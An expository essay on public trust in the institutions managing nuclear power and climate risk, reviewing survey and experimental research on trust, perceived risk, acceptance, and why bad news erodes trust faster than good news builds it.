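# Public trust in the institutions that manage nuclear power and climate risk, and whether it is consistent

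## What it means to trust the institutions behind a dangerous technology

A bad accident at a nuclear power station can spread radioactive material over a wide area, and burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which warms the climate. Few people can measure either danger themselves, so the public depends on companies, public agencies, scientists and governments to assess and limit it. Psychologists and sociologists have studied this dependence since the 1970s, when disputes over nuclear reactors drew them to the subject. They ask how people come to trust these institutions, what destroys that trust, and whether people hold nuclear power and fossil fuels to the same standard.

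### Who relies on whom

A visitor to a nuclear reactor can learn little about its safety by looking, because safety depends on things like the state of the welds, the training of the night shift and the height of the sea wall, and because nobody can see or smell radiation. IPUR's *Nuclear Power* (2026), a white paper from the Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk in Singapore, argues that nuclear power therefore obliges people to rely on institutions to assess and manage the risk.

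Three institutions matter most, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Characteristics of a Trusted Nuclear Regulator* (2024), a guide by regulators for regulators, gives each a different role. The operator, the company or state body that runs the plant, has the prime responsibility for its safety. The regulator, the public body that licenses and inspects plants, makes sure that the operator meets that responsibility. The government decides whether the country will have nuclear power at all. People have different questions about each institution. The questions IPUR lists are whether the safety standards are strict enough, whether the regulator has the expertise, independence and money to watch the operator, and whether the operator is competent and honest.

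Climate change involves a different set of institutions, with scientists who warn, companies that emit, and governments that tax and regulate. Most people need no persuading that fallout is harmful, but they rely on scientists to tell them that a warming climate is dangerous at all, and how dangerous it is. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, a review of research on trust, describe a survey of agricultural advisers in which those with more trust in scientific sources were more likely to believe in climate change. They also cite work in which people's existing knowledge, attitudes and values influenced which sources they chose, so belief and trust may reinforce each other. A household that pays a carbon tax cannot observe the warming it has helped to avoid, so it has to trust the government or an economist that the tax works.

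### Trust, confidence and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on an institution because one expects it to mean well and act well. *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines social trust in nearly the same way, as a willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment or public health. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White) gives the example of someone planning a walk in April who listens to the weather forecaster, believing that the forecaster knows more about the weather than they do and will report it honestly.

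Confidence is a narrower expectation, based on past performance, that an institution will do its job competently. A driver can have confidence in a garage whose repairs have held for ten years without knowing what the mechanic cares about. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model*, base a theory on this contrast, in which trust comes from judging that the other party shares one's values and confidence comes from the other party's record. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested that theory on people taking advice about risk and concluded that the quality of an adviser's past advice and the similarity of the adviser's values to their own work as separate factors.

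Not everyone distinguishes trust from confidence in the same way. In *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication*, Renn and Levine describe confidence as trust that has not been disappointed for a long time. They divide trust into perceived competence, objectivity, fairness, consistency (predictable behaviour) and faith in the other's good will, and they think a surplus of one can make up for a lack of another. For example, people may still listen to a company with an obvious stake in the outcome if it treats its critics' arguments fairly.

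An institution is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whatever people think of it. The Nuclear Energy Agency's guide for regulators lists independence, competence, openness, honesty and fairness among the marks of a trusted regulator, and says that a regulator must earn trust rather than expect it because of its office. Since trust and trustworthiness are separate, the public may trust a negligent operator or doubt a careful one.

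### Perceived risk, and acceptance without trust

Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, as distinct from the measurable harm it causes. A nervous flyer who drives to the airport without worry perceives more risk in the safer part of the journey. Acceptance is the willingness to see a technology or policy used, and it can exist without trust. A commuter who thinks the railway company is greedy and badly run still takes the train every morning because the alternative is two hours in traffic.

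The commuter's reasoning applies to reactors too. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, set out a simple model of risky choice from Elke Weber's earlier research:

willingness to take the risk = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk

Here *b* stands for how much the person minds risk. Suppose a villager scores a proposed reactor at 8 for benefit and 4 for risk, with *b* equal to 1. Willingness is then 8 − 4 = 4. If the operator lies about a leak at another plant and the villager's risk score rises to 7, willingness drops to 1. The villager has lost trust in the operator but would still, on balance, accept the reactor. Weber and her co-workers made the model for personal choices about things like money and sport, so applying it to a public technology extends it, but the example shows why a loss of trust need not lead to opposition.

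Real populations behave somewhat like the villager. Bearth and Siegrist report that in Britain, worry about climate change and energy security was associated with support for nuclear power only when researchers framed the support as "reluctant". Social scientists use the term "reluctant acceptance" for tolerating nuclear power as a lesser evil. In the United States, Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that specialises in nuclear energy, surveyed 1,016 adults in May 2026 and found about three-fourths in favour of using it, the highest share since the series began in 1983. In its commentary on the result, the firm refers to a "time of distrust".

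The mismatch can also go the other way. *Radiation knowledge and anxiety levels among residents* is a survey of people living near the world's first AP1000 reactor, in China. Of the respondents, 71.1% had strong or fairly strong trust in the safety of the country's nuclear plants, but only 26.8% thought the benefits of nuclear power outweighed its risks. Roughly a third thought the benefits and risks were equal, and nearly as many were unsure.

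The Nuclear Energy Agency's guide states that regulators need the public's confidence in their work but do not need to seek acceptance of nuclear power itself. Even a committed opponent of reactors who lives ten kilometres from one has good reason to want a trustworthy regulator.

### Dread and the other qualities of a feared risk

Doubts about managers are only part of what makes a technology seem dangerous. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge thirty activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Besides overall risk and benefit, the participants rated each item on nine qualities. The ratings clustered into two groups, which the researchers named dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk covers hazards that people fear at gut level and that can kill many at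 once, and unknown risk covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects or poorly understood. Later studies added lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits to the dread group.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the exercise in 2013 with 75 Americans whom they recruited online. The scores below run from 1 to 7.

| Quality (what a 7 means) | Nuclear power | Average of all 30 items |
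|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 2.85 |
| Controllable by one's own skill or care | 2.19 | 4.32 |
| Catastrophic, killing many at once | 5.97 | 3.19 |
| Dreaded at gut level | 5.28 | 2.84 |
| Certain to be fatal if something goes wrong | 5.71 | 4.16 |
| Old and familiar | 3.73 | 5.33 |
| Delayed in its effects | 4.39 | 3.59 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 3.59 | 2.99 |
| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.40 |

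Participants rated nuclear power the least voluntary, least controllable, newest and most dreaded of the thirty items, and the most likely to kill if something went wrong. Only commercial aviation scored higher for catastrophe, and only slightly (6.00). But participants thought scientists understood the risks of reactors about as well as those of anything else on the list. Nuclear power stood out because people exposed to it did not choose the exposure and cannot control it, so someone else is in charge. The qualities that most raise the perceived risk of nuclear power are largely the ones that make people dependent on institutions.

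High perceived risk does not determine whether people accept a technology, either. In the 2013 study, handguns had the highest perceived risk (77, on a scale where the least risky item got 10) and nuclear power the next highest (64). Yet when asked how much safer each item would have to become, participants on average wanted almost no change for handguns. They wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, and cars, with a perceived risk of only 50, to be nearly eight times safer. In 1978, people had tended to want the biggest safety improvements for the items they considered riskiest, but by 2013 that correlation had almost disappeared. The handgun average can conceal people who want guns to be far safer alongside people who would tolerate more danger, and a sample of 75 participants, just over half of them Democrats, is weak evidence about a whole country.

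The original list included electric power but not climate change. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, added global warming and other newer worries and put the questions to 382 people. Dread and unknown risk emerged again from the group averages, but only modestly from individuals' answers. The two qualities describe how a population distinguishes between hazards better than they describe how any one person thinks.

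### Asking people whether they trust

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it, and the result depends heavily on the question. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people "how much confidence do you have in the authorities regulating the following items?" and had them answer from 1 to 7 for each of 33 hazards. That question is about competence, and they asked separately how far people thought the authorities were "motivated to prevent negative consequences" from each hazard.

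On the competence question, authorities scored 3.85 for nuclear power and 2.64 for climate change, the lowest of all 33. Climate change also had the highest perceived risk, at 6.02 against 4.57 for nuclear power. The participants were mostly Dutch and German students and American online workers, with an average age under 27, so the figures are weak evidence about whole populations. The wording is also awkward, because nuclear power has a regulator but it is far less clear which authority respondents should picture for climate change. Some may have been expressing despair at governments.

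Questions about acceptance are different. Bisconti Research asks Americans how strongly they favour or oppose "the use of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity". *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025), from the American Nuclear Society's news service, ANS Nuclear Cafe, reprints that wording in full. Bisconti's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2025) also asks people to rate the safety of the plants now operating from 1 to 7, which measures perceived risk. Neither question mentions an operator or a regulator. Newspapers often report answers to questions about trust, acceptance and perceived risk as if they showed the same thing.

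Regulators also commission polls about themselves, such as the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Awareness of and trust in Canada's nuclear regulator* (2025). In FOCUS's *Public Opinion Survey for NRA, June 2025* (2025), a poll for Slovakia's nuclear regulator, respondents said which of several bodies they trusted. The share naming the government rose from 5% to 10%, and so did the share trusting none of them. FOCUS calls its figures a level of "trustworthiness", though a poll can only record whether people trust a body. The French regulator's long-running barometer also asks about expectations. In 2025, 83% of respondents agreed that operators must protect their plants against every risk, even very improbable ones, according to ASNR (2025). People could agree with that because they deeply distrust operators or because they firmly believe operators already do it.

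### What each kind of study can establish

Among the 1,070 people in the study by Pauer and colleagues, those with more confidence in authorities tended to see slightly less risk. The correlation between average confidence and average perceived risk was −0.22, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other, and the correlation does not establish which causes which.

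Researchers disagree on the direction of the link between trust and acceptance. *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)*, a survey of people living near the Qinshan plant in China, treats trust as the cause and acceptance as the effect. *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage* instead uses acceptance of the storage site to predict trust in what the authorities say about it. Both report a positive link, and survey answers from a single date are consistent with either direction.

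Pauer and colleagues cite a panel study, which questions the same people more than once, in which Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist measured trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima plant. That earlier trust predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards. Because the trust was measured first, the later responses could not have produced it, but something else, such as a lifelong political outlook, could have shaped both. Polls that interview a new sample each year are even weaker on this point, since they show that a country has shifted but not who changed their mind.

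An experiment can avoid the problem of a hidden third factor by assigning people to groups at random. Fox-Glassman and Weber randomly assigned 42 of their participants to judge benefits and 33 to judge risks, then asked everyone how much safer each technology ought to be. The two groups gave similar answers, so thinking about benefits first seems not to have changed people's standards, although groups of that size would miss a small effect. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a critical review, Siegrist (2021) concludes that most studies of trust are surveys that offer little evidence about cause and effect, and calls for more experiments. Experimenters can vary what people read about an operator but cannot randomly expose people to a reactor accident, so research on how real accidents affect trust has to rely on panels and repeated polls.

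## How trust affects judgments of risk and benefit

People who trust the institutions in charge of a hazard tend to judge it less dangerous and more useful. One explanation is that trust comes first, and people who cannot judge a reactor for themselves infer its safety from what they think of those who run it. A competing explanation is that people already like or dislike nuclear power, and that feeling influences everything they say about it, including whether they trust the regulator. For a government that wants public support for reactors, reforming a compromised regulator should win people over only if trust comes first. Otherwise the reform may be right for other reasons but will change few minds about nuclear power.

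### From trust to acceptance

Suppose a utility wants to build a reactor twenty kilometres from someone's house. The resident cannot calculate the chance of an accident but has an opinion of the utility and the inspectors. A resident who trusts them thinks they will probably prevent accidents, and so perceives less risk. The resident also believes the utility's promises of steady power and local jobs, and so perceives more benefit. Whether the resident accepts the reactor then depends on how the perceived benefit compares with the perceived risk. Social scientists call this sequence, from trust through perceived risk and benefit to acceptance, the causal chain.

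Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, report that the results of research on trust have very consistently fit the chain, although the links are much stronger in some studies than in others.

Whitfield, Rosa and colleagues (2009), in *The Future of Nuclear Power*, used a national survey of Americans to estimate how trust and perceived risk are linked to support for nuclear power. They used structural equation modelling, in which researchers use theory to decide which measured variables are linked and in which direction, then calculate how strong each link must be to reproduce the correlations in the data. Trust in the nuclear industry and its regulators was linked to greater support, with a strength of 0.52, where 0 would mean no link. Perceived risk was linked to lower support, with a strength of 0.43.

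Trust also raises support indirectly, by lowering perceived risk. This indirect effect is the strength of the arrow from trust to perceived risk multiplied by the strength of the arrow from perceived risk to support, which is −0.43. If the first arrow were −0.5 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the indirect effect would be about 0.22. Adding the direct effect of 0.52 would give a total effect of 0.74. The direct effect means that trust went with support even among people who perceived the same amount of risk. Whitfield and colleagues explained attitudes by perceived risk, trust, values and beliefs, but not perceived benefit, so some of the direct effect may run through perceived benefit.

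Trust in the institutions that run and inspect reactors was associated with support for nuclear power. Trust in environmental institutions did not predict attitudes to nuclear power, and neither did worry about global environmental problems. This makes it less likely that the association only reflects some people being more trusting in general.

People who valued family, patriotism and stability were also more in favour of nuclear power, and people most concerned for the welfare of other humans and species were less so, even after the researchers allowed for trust and perceived risk. Overall, 42% of respondents supported nuclear power, 28% opposed it and 30% were unsure. Big Think's *New Study Provides Clues on How to Build Public Support for Nuclear* points out that the survey dates from 1997, so the data were already old when the paper came out.

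In Wiley's press release *Values predict attitudes toward nuclear power* (2009), the researchers call a deficit of public trust "the primary cause" of attitudes to nuclear power, but one survey cannot establish that. Researchers who use structural equations choose the direction of each causal link before they estimate its strength, and a model with some links reversed will often fit the same data equally well.

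### Shared values and past performance

Earle and Siegrist's trust, confidence and cooperation model adds an earlier stage, in which people sort what they learn about an institution into information about morality and information about performance. Morality covers the institution's values and intentions, such as whether a utility puts its neighbours' safety above its dividend. People trust the institution if they judge its values similar to their own. Performance covers what the institution has done and the rules that limit what it can do next, and good performance gives people confidence. Both trust and confidence can lead to cooperation, such as supporting a policy, buying a product or tolerating a reactor nearby.

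In the model, trust outweighs performance because it shapes how people judge performance. A good record therefore does little to help an institution whose values people reject. For example, if a plant has run for ten years without a reported accident, residents who think the operator shares their priorities see skill in that record. Those who think it cares only about money may put the record down to luck or suspect that accidents went unreported.

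Twyman and colleagues tested the model with 152 students at University College London. The students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and taking ecstasy, after seeing a figure from each of two advisers, one from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures were close to the true risk, and the other's were scattered around it four times as widely. For the first sixteen activities, the students saw the right answer after each estimate, so they could learn which adviser to believe. The researchers also wrote a short description of each adviser's opinions, in which one adviser agreed with the student on five statements, such as that money matters more than most things, and the other disagreed on all five.

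For the next sixteen activities the students got no feedback, and the researchers measured which adviser's figure each estimate was closer to. On a scale where 0.5 means equal reliance on both, the more accurate adviser scored 0.61 when it was the government agency and 0.58 when it was the consumer organisation. Students also relied more on an adviser who shared their values, and even on one of their own sex and age group. Because the researchers controlled the advisers' accuracy and values, the experiment is good evidence that accuracy and shared values both produce trust.

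Twyman and colleagues took these separate effects as support for the model. But neither effect seemed to alter the other, which is hard to reconcile with Earle and Siegrist's claim that trust shapes how people interpret an institution's record. If it does, an adviser's accuracy should matter more to students who share the adviser's values. With only 19 students in each subgroup, though, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

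The students moved towards the figure given by the adviser they trusted, whether it was high or low. Trust should therefore lower perceived risk only when the trusted institution is reassuring people. People who trust an authority that issues warnings may see more risk, and Pauer and colleagues give this as a reason why trust and perceived risk rise together for some hazards. Utilities mostly reassure people about reactors, while climate scientists mostly warn about warming, so trust in utilities should lower perceived risk and trust in climate scientists should raise it.

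Earle and Siegrist tested whether a fair procedure earns regulators trust whatever they decide, as regulators often hope. They mailed questionnaires to residents of Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland. Each described a hazard, a fair or unfair way of reaching a decision about it, and a policy that either tightened controls or kept them to a minimum. When people thought the issue morally important, their trust depended on the policy, and a fair procedure made no difference. When the issue mattered little to them, a fair procedure raised trust moderately, and the policy made no difference. Earle and Siegrist count nuclear power among the issues that many people find morally charged, so a well-run public inquiry may not settle an argument about a reactor.

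They explain the result by value similarity, meaning that a policy shows what the managers care about and people trust managers who care about the same things. But the result would look the same if people already had a preferred outcome and trusted whoever delivered it. Trust would then follow from people's attitudes, as the rival explanation claims.

### One feeling behind every answer

The rival explanation is that people use the affect heuristic, judging a thing's risks and benefits by their overall good or bad feeling about it. *The role of affect and worldviews as orienting dispositions* (Peters and Slovic, 1996) discusses how such feelings, together with people's broader outlook on the world, influence their decisions about nuclear power.

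People who think a technology is dangerous usually also think it is less useful. A technology can be both dangerous and useful, just as a strong medicine may have serious side effects that patients accept because it works. The pattern makes sense if both judgments express the same dislike of the technology.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, found that perceived risk and perceived benefit were inversely related, and that this relationship weakened once they held trust constant. Trust may therefore be the source of both judgments. But if the trust rating itself expresses a general feeling about the hazard, holding it constant would also remove some of that feeling, and the relationship would weaken even if trust were not the source.

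In research on food technologies, Eiser, Miles and Frewer developed the idea that trust is one of several expressions of a general attitude. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, tested this idea with three sets of British survey data on genetically modified food. They compared the causal chain, in which trust influences acceptability, with the associationist view, in which a general evaluation of the technology drives the specific answers about it. Affect accounted for much of the variation shared by perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust in regulation and acceptability. They concluded that trust was an expression of how acceptable people found the food rather than a cause of it. If the same is true of nuclear power, polls showing low trust in a nuclear regulator may mostly reflect dislike of reactors.

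Trust may affect judgments of nuclear power somewhat differently. Nuclear regulators have had decades to build up a record, and people who live near a plant often know someone who works there, so they can base their judgments on more than a feeling.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Trust in Government and Effective Nuclear Safety Governance in Great Britain*, reversed the usual analysis by asking what predicts trust. YouGov surveyed 1,007 Britons for them in April 2015. Asked to consider the government's record on public health, food, water and road safety, 24% agreed that it was trustworthy on nuclear safety and emergencies, and 42% disagreed. On planning to limit the damage from a nuclear catastrophe, 28% trusted the government and 52% did not.

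People who saw more risk in new reactors were less likely to call the government trustworthy. Each extra unit of perceived risk was associated with about 23% lower odds of a high trust rating according to the researchers' formula, although the text of their paper gives 33%. Perceived risk from older reactors did not significantly predict trust, although 56% of respondents rated the radiation danger from those reactors as high, compared with 40% for new ones. Perhaps perceived risk from new reactors was more closely linked to trust because the government was promoting those reactors. How much people knew about nuclear power did not significantly predict trust either.

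The strongest predictor was which party people intended to vote for. The odds of rating the government highly were seven or eight times as great for intending Conservative voters as for intending Labour voters. Conservatives led the government at the time, and Lam and colleagues suggest that Labour voters might become the more trusting group under a Labour government. Much of what people said about nuclear safety therefore probably reflected loyalty or hostility to the party in power and had little to do with reactors or inspectors.

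Respondents also rated the government on seven qualities, including competence, fairness, openness and integrity. A single underlying factor accounted for 57% of the variation in these ratings, and people who thought the government honest mostly thought it capable as well. Twyman and colleagues could separate trust from confidence by using two invented advisers, but the distinction is much less clear when people rate a government they already like or dislike.

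Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for the New Behavioral Model in Energy Transition Age*, analyzed a 2018 survey of 1,027 people in South Korea and Japan. They tested whether perceived risk affects attitudes to nuclear power, and whether those attitudes lead to actions against it, such as signing petitions, donating money and joining demonstrations. They also tested the reverse, and found links in both directions. The reverse links are plausible, since someone who has marched against a reactor has a reason to go on believing that it is dangerous. Trust in government had more influence on perceived risk and attitudes in Japan, and trust in the media had more in Korea. Because people were surveyed only once, the data cannot show which direction is right.

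### What could tell the explanations apart

If a general feeling about nuclear power determines people's answers about both trust and risk, then among people with the same feeling, those who trust the regulator more should not see less risk. Poortinga and Pidgeon's finding on affect suggests this pattern for genetically modified food. But a person may have come to hate reactors because an operator lied. An analyst who controls for that hatred would also remove the effect of the lie, and would wrongly conclude that trust had no effect.

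The panel study that began before the Fukushima accident also cannot show whether early distrust caused the later alarm, because a long-standing dislike of nuclear power could have caused both.

Experiments could test whether trust shapes judgments of risk or whether a general feeling about nuclear power shapes both. Researchers might tell half of their participants that inspectors had been taking gifts from the operator, and tell them nothing new about the reactor or its benefits. If trust comes first, those participants should see more risk. In a second experiment, researchers could tell half of the participants only that the reactor will cut their electricity bills. If a general feeling is at work, those participants should trust the regulator more, though they have learned nothing about it. Both effects might appear, since the explanations are compatible. A scandal could turn someone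 against nuclear power, and that dislike could then affect how they judge the next regulator.

An easier test is possible in countries where one agency oversees both hospital X-rays and reactors. If people judge the agency by its conduct, they should trust it about equally in both roles, unless it does one job better than the other. Pauer and colleagues' participants rated their trust in the authorities at 4.86 out of 7 for X-rays and 3.85 for nuclear power, which is consistent with feelings about the technology affecting trust. However, the question did not name an agency, and participants may have had different ones in mind.

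In a 2021 review, Siegrist called for experiments on this question and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and with the group of people surveyed.

### Do people rely on trust when they feel ignorant?

People may rely on trust when they know little about a risk. Someone who has cycled for thirty years can judge the risks of cycling without a ministry's advice, but hardly anyone has comparable experience of nuclear reactors.

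Siegrist and Cvetkovich tested this guess. They asked 91 students at an American university to rate 25 technologies and activities for risk, benefit, their own knowledge and their trust in the authorities responsible. For hazards that the students knew little about, trust correlated strongly with perceived risk and perceived benefit. For hazards that they knew well, the researchers found no significant correlation. The result was consistent with the causal chain, because people who know little about a hazard have a reason to start from trust.

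Some researchers held that trust strongly shapes perceived risk, and others that it barely matters. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, argued that the evidence supported neither view and that the strength of the link depended mainly on how morally important people find the issue and how much they think they know about it.

Later tests of the condition about knowledge gave mixed results. For example, three studies of support for policies on student loans and pollution backed it, but three others, on COVID-19, meat-eating and climate change, did not. Most tests used a single hazard, so Pauer and colleagues repeated the original study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, including the original 25. They registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not try several and report whichever one worked. Participants answered the original questions, except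 that they rated the risk for their own country instead of "for the United States society". Because the question about authorities concerns their competence, both studies measured something closer to confidence than to trust.

Higher trust went with lower perceived risk, with a standardised coefficient of −0.16. Because everyone rated 33 hazards, the researchers could compare each person's answers with that person's own average. When someone's trust in the authorities was one standard deviation above their own average, their risk rating tended to be 0.16 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average, and for most ratings in the study it was between 1.5 and 2 points. Someone who gave the authorities nearly 5 for one hazard and 3 for another would therefore typically rate the risk of the first only a quarter to a third of a point lower.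 Higher trust also went with higher perceived benefit, with a coefficient of 0.16.

These effects are small and averaged over very different hazards, and the strength of the link varied considerably among them.

The replication did not support the 2000 finding that trust matters much more to people who know little about a hazard. The coefficient was −0.15 where people felt they knew relatively little and −0.18 where they felt they knew a lot, so trust mattered slightly more to those who felt informed. This gap was so small that it took 35,310 ratings to detect, and it does not show that experts rely heavily on trust. The large difference found in 2000 did not reappear when Pauer and colleagues used only the original 25 hazards, or when they copied the original method of analysis. Asking about the authorities' good intentions instead of their competence gave the same reversed pattern. For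 perceived benefit, knowledge made no significant difference to how much trust mattered.

Pauer and colleagues offer two explanations. The original study, from 2000, included so few students that its result may have been due to chance. Or people may have changed since then, because most can now look up a hazard online and may feel less need for an authority's opinion. One new survey is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Some hazards, such as asteroid impacts, still showed the old pattern, while others, such as bicycles, showed the opposite. The researchers could not find a rule that separated the two kinds.

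The replication does not undermine the rest of the trust, confidence and cooperation model. It did not test whether moral importance affects the link between trust and perceived risk, and the idea that shared values and past performance lead to cooperation by different paths does not depend on people feeling ignorant. But it removes a reason to expect public education to make trust less important, because its results suggest that people who learn about reactors will still judge them partly by what they think of the authorities.

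Pauer and colleagues also asked participants how much personal control they felt over each hazard, from much less than they would like, through just the right amount, to much more than they would like. Trust was more strongly associated with lower perceived risk among people who felt they had too little control (a coefficient of −0.13) than among those who felt they had more (−0.10). The researchers explain this with compensatory control theory, which holds that people who cannot manage a threat themselves regain a sense of order by believing that someone powerful is managing it. Earlier work by three members of the team had similarly found that trust in authorities predicted how people judged a risk only among those who lacked control over it, and that trust in industry did not.

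For hazards that people encountered often, the coefficient was −0.27 where they felt they had too little control and −0.20 where they did not. For hazards they seldom encountered, it was −0.17 in both cases.

The researchers treat these analyses as exploratory because their preregistration described them only vaguely, so the pattern needs to be tested in a new sample before anyone relies on it. Even if it holds, it would explain less about nuclear power than it first seems to. People do feel they have too little control over reactors, but participants rated their everyday contact with nuclear power at only 1.89 out of 7, and for hazards people rarely encounter, having too little control did not change how much trust mattered.

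## Why bad news changes trust more than good news

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, used nuclear power as a test case to study what changes people's trust in an institution, which a survey of current trust does not show. His asymmetry principle holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He thought public quarrels over risk were a side effect of a very participatory democracy, in which changes in technology and society were systematically destroying trust, rather than a result of ignorance or irrationality.

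### Forty-five pieces of news about a power plant

Slovic and three colleagues asked 103 students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community and gave them 45 invented news items about it. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and how strongly, on a scale up to 7.

Some pairs of items described opposite outcomes. When told that people living near the plant were in worse health than average, 50.0% of the students rated the effect on their trust at 6 or 7, compared with 18.3% when told that the neighbours' health was better than average.

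Slovic reported only the share of students who chose these extreme ratings, which could have exaggerated the gap. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report the averages for all the responses. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07, so the asymmetry remained, at a ratio of about three to two.

Falsified records, staff drunk on the job, the lack of an adequate emergency plan, a cover-up and a lie to the government did the most damage to trust. An accident at a plant in another state and a serious accident that the staff brought under control did much less. Among the good news, a local board with the power to close the plant had the largest effect. A year without problems had one of the smallest, much smaller than five years without problems.

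The averages depend on which events the researchers listed, and a lie to the government has no equally dramatic opposite, so the mirror-image items are better evidence. All the answers were students' predictions of how they would react to a single sentence, whereas a real resident hears news from many sources over many years.

Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events are easier to notice, because an accident or a lie happens on a particular day, while nobody can say how many good events there are in a day of safe operation. Bad events also carry more weight. People find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Distrust also sustains itself, because people who distrust an operator avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret what they do hear in line with their suspicions.

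### What a quiet year can prove

Giving more weight to bad news may look like a quirk of human psychology, but it can also be sound reasoning. Suppose a resident thinks the operator of the local plant is either careful or careless, and that careful is four times as likely. The odds are 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance that the operator is careful. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the new odds after a piece of news:

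new odds = old odds × (probability of the news if the operator is careful ÷ probability of the news if it is careless)

The ratio in brackets measures the diagnostic value of the news, or how strongly it distinguishes a trustworthy operator from an untrustworthy one. News with a ratio of 1 should not change the resident's mind, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the news should change it. The figures below are invented for illustration.

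| News | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Ratio | Odds after the news, starting from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet year | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| A discovered cover-up | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A quiet year raises the resident's estimate of the chance that the operator is careful from 80% to about 81%, while a discovered cover-up lowers it to about 29%. The cover-up cuts the odds from 4 to 0.4, and each quiet year multiplies them by only 1.1, so the resident needs 25 quiet years to trust the operator as much as before.

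The resident in this example is not biased. A quiet year is only weak evidence that an operator is careful, because careless operators also have quiet years nine times out of ten. A cover-up is strong evidence that an operator is careless, because careful operators hardly ever have one. Trust also does not have to decline over time. If a careless operator had one cover-up a decade, the resident's odds that it was careful would grow about 2.4 times over nine quiet years, then fall to a tenth of that after the cover-up. A careful operator would have one cover-up a century, and 99 quiet years would far outweigh it. Over a long enough time, the resident would learn to tell the two apart.

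The conclusion depends partly on the assumption that careless operators seldom get into visible trouble. If they had a quiet year only half the time, each quiet year would nearly double the odds that an operator is careful, and four would offset the cover-up. The conclusion also assumes that cover-ups are much more common among careless operators. A resident who thinks every company hides things should hardly react on learning that this one did.

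The calculation also treats the operator as permanently careful or careless. If new owners dismiss the managers who hid the problem, the cover-up is weaker evidence about how the plant is run now, and 25 years is longer than the resident needs to wait. The calculation also assumes that the resident counts the quiet years. Someone who notices only scandals will end up distrusting careful and careless operators alike, so Slovic's point about noticing bad events matters even for people who reason well.

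### Do people reason this way?

Psychologists who study first impressions have a similar explanation for why bad behaviour counts for more. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) write in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* that "bad people often behave morally, but good people rarely behave immorally". Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013) found in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions* that people gave more weight to whichever behaviour they thought was rarer. Immoral acts therefore counted for more when participants judged someone's morality, and impressive performances when they judged someone's ability.

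Bad news should count for more than good news when people judge an operator's competence, as well as its honesty. Almost every operator avoids a serious accident almost every year, so an accident is more informative than a year without one. Good news counts for more in activities like chess, where a brilliant game is rare and reveals a strong player.

The same logic fits how people use advice. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people's reliance on an adviser fell more when accurate advice became mediocre than it rose when poor advice improved to the same level. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, a study of how people use a machine's recommendations, cites this result and suggests a reason. Someone who expects accurate advice has cause to doubt that expectation after one wild error, but someone who expects erratic advice learns little from a good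 answer, since erratic advice is sometimes right.

If diagnostic value fully explained the asymmetry, it should disappear when good and bad news are equally informative. Siegel and colleagues tested something close to this. Their participants watched two characters repeatedly decide whether to give a stranger painful electric shocks for money. One would do it for about £0.43 a shock, and the other wanted £2.40. The researchers matched the two sequences of decisions so that they were equally informative about the characters.

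Participants were less certain of their opinion of the worse character and changed it more readily. If people treat institutions similarly, distrust should be easier to reverse than Slovic's account implies, as long as people see enough of what the institution does next. Participants in the experiment had to watch every choice, but a resident who distrusts the local utility probably won't attend its open day.

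In *Vulnerability or resilience*, Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023) found signs of an asymmetry that diagnostic value does not explain. Chinese students could take 10 yuan each for themselves and an anonymous partner, or let the partner choose between an even split of 15 yuan each and a selfish split of 8 for the student and 22 for the partner. The partner was actually a computer program. Students' willingness to rely on the partner rose by 0.40 on a nine-point scale after an even split and fell by 1.32 after a selfish one.

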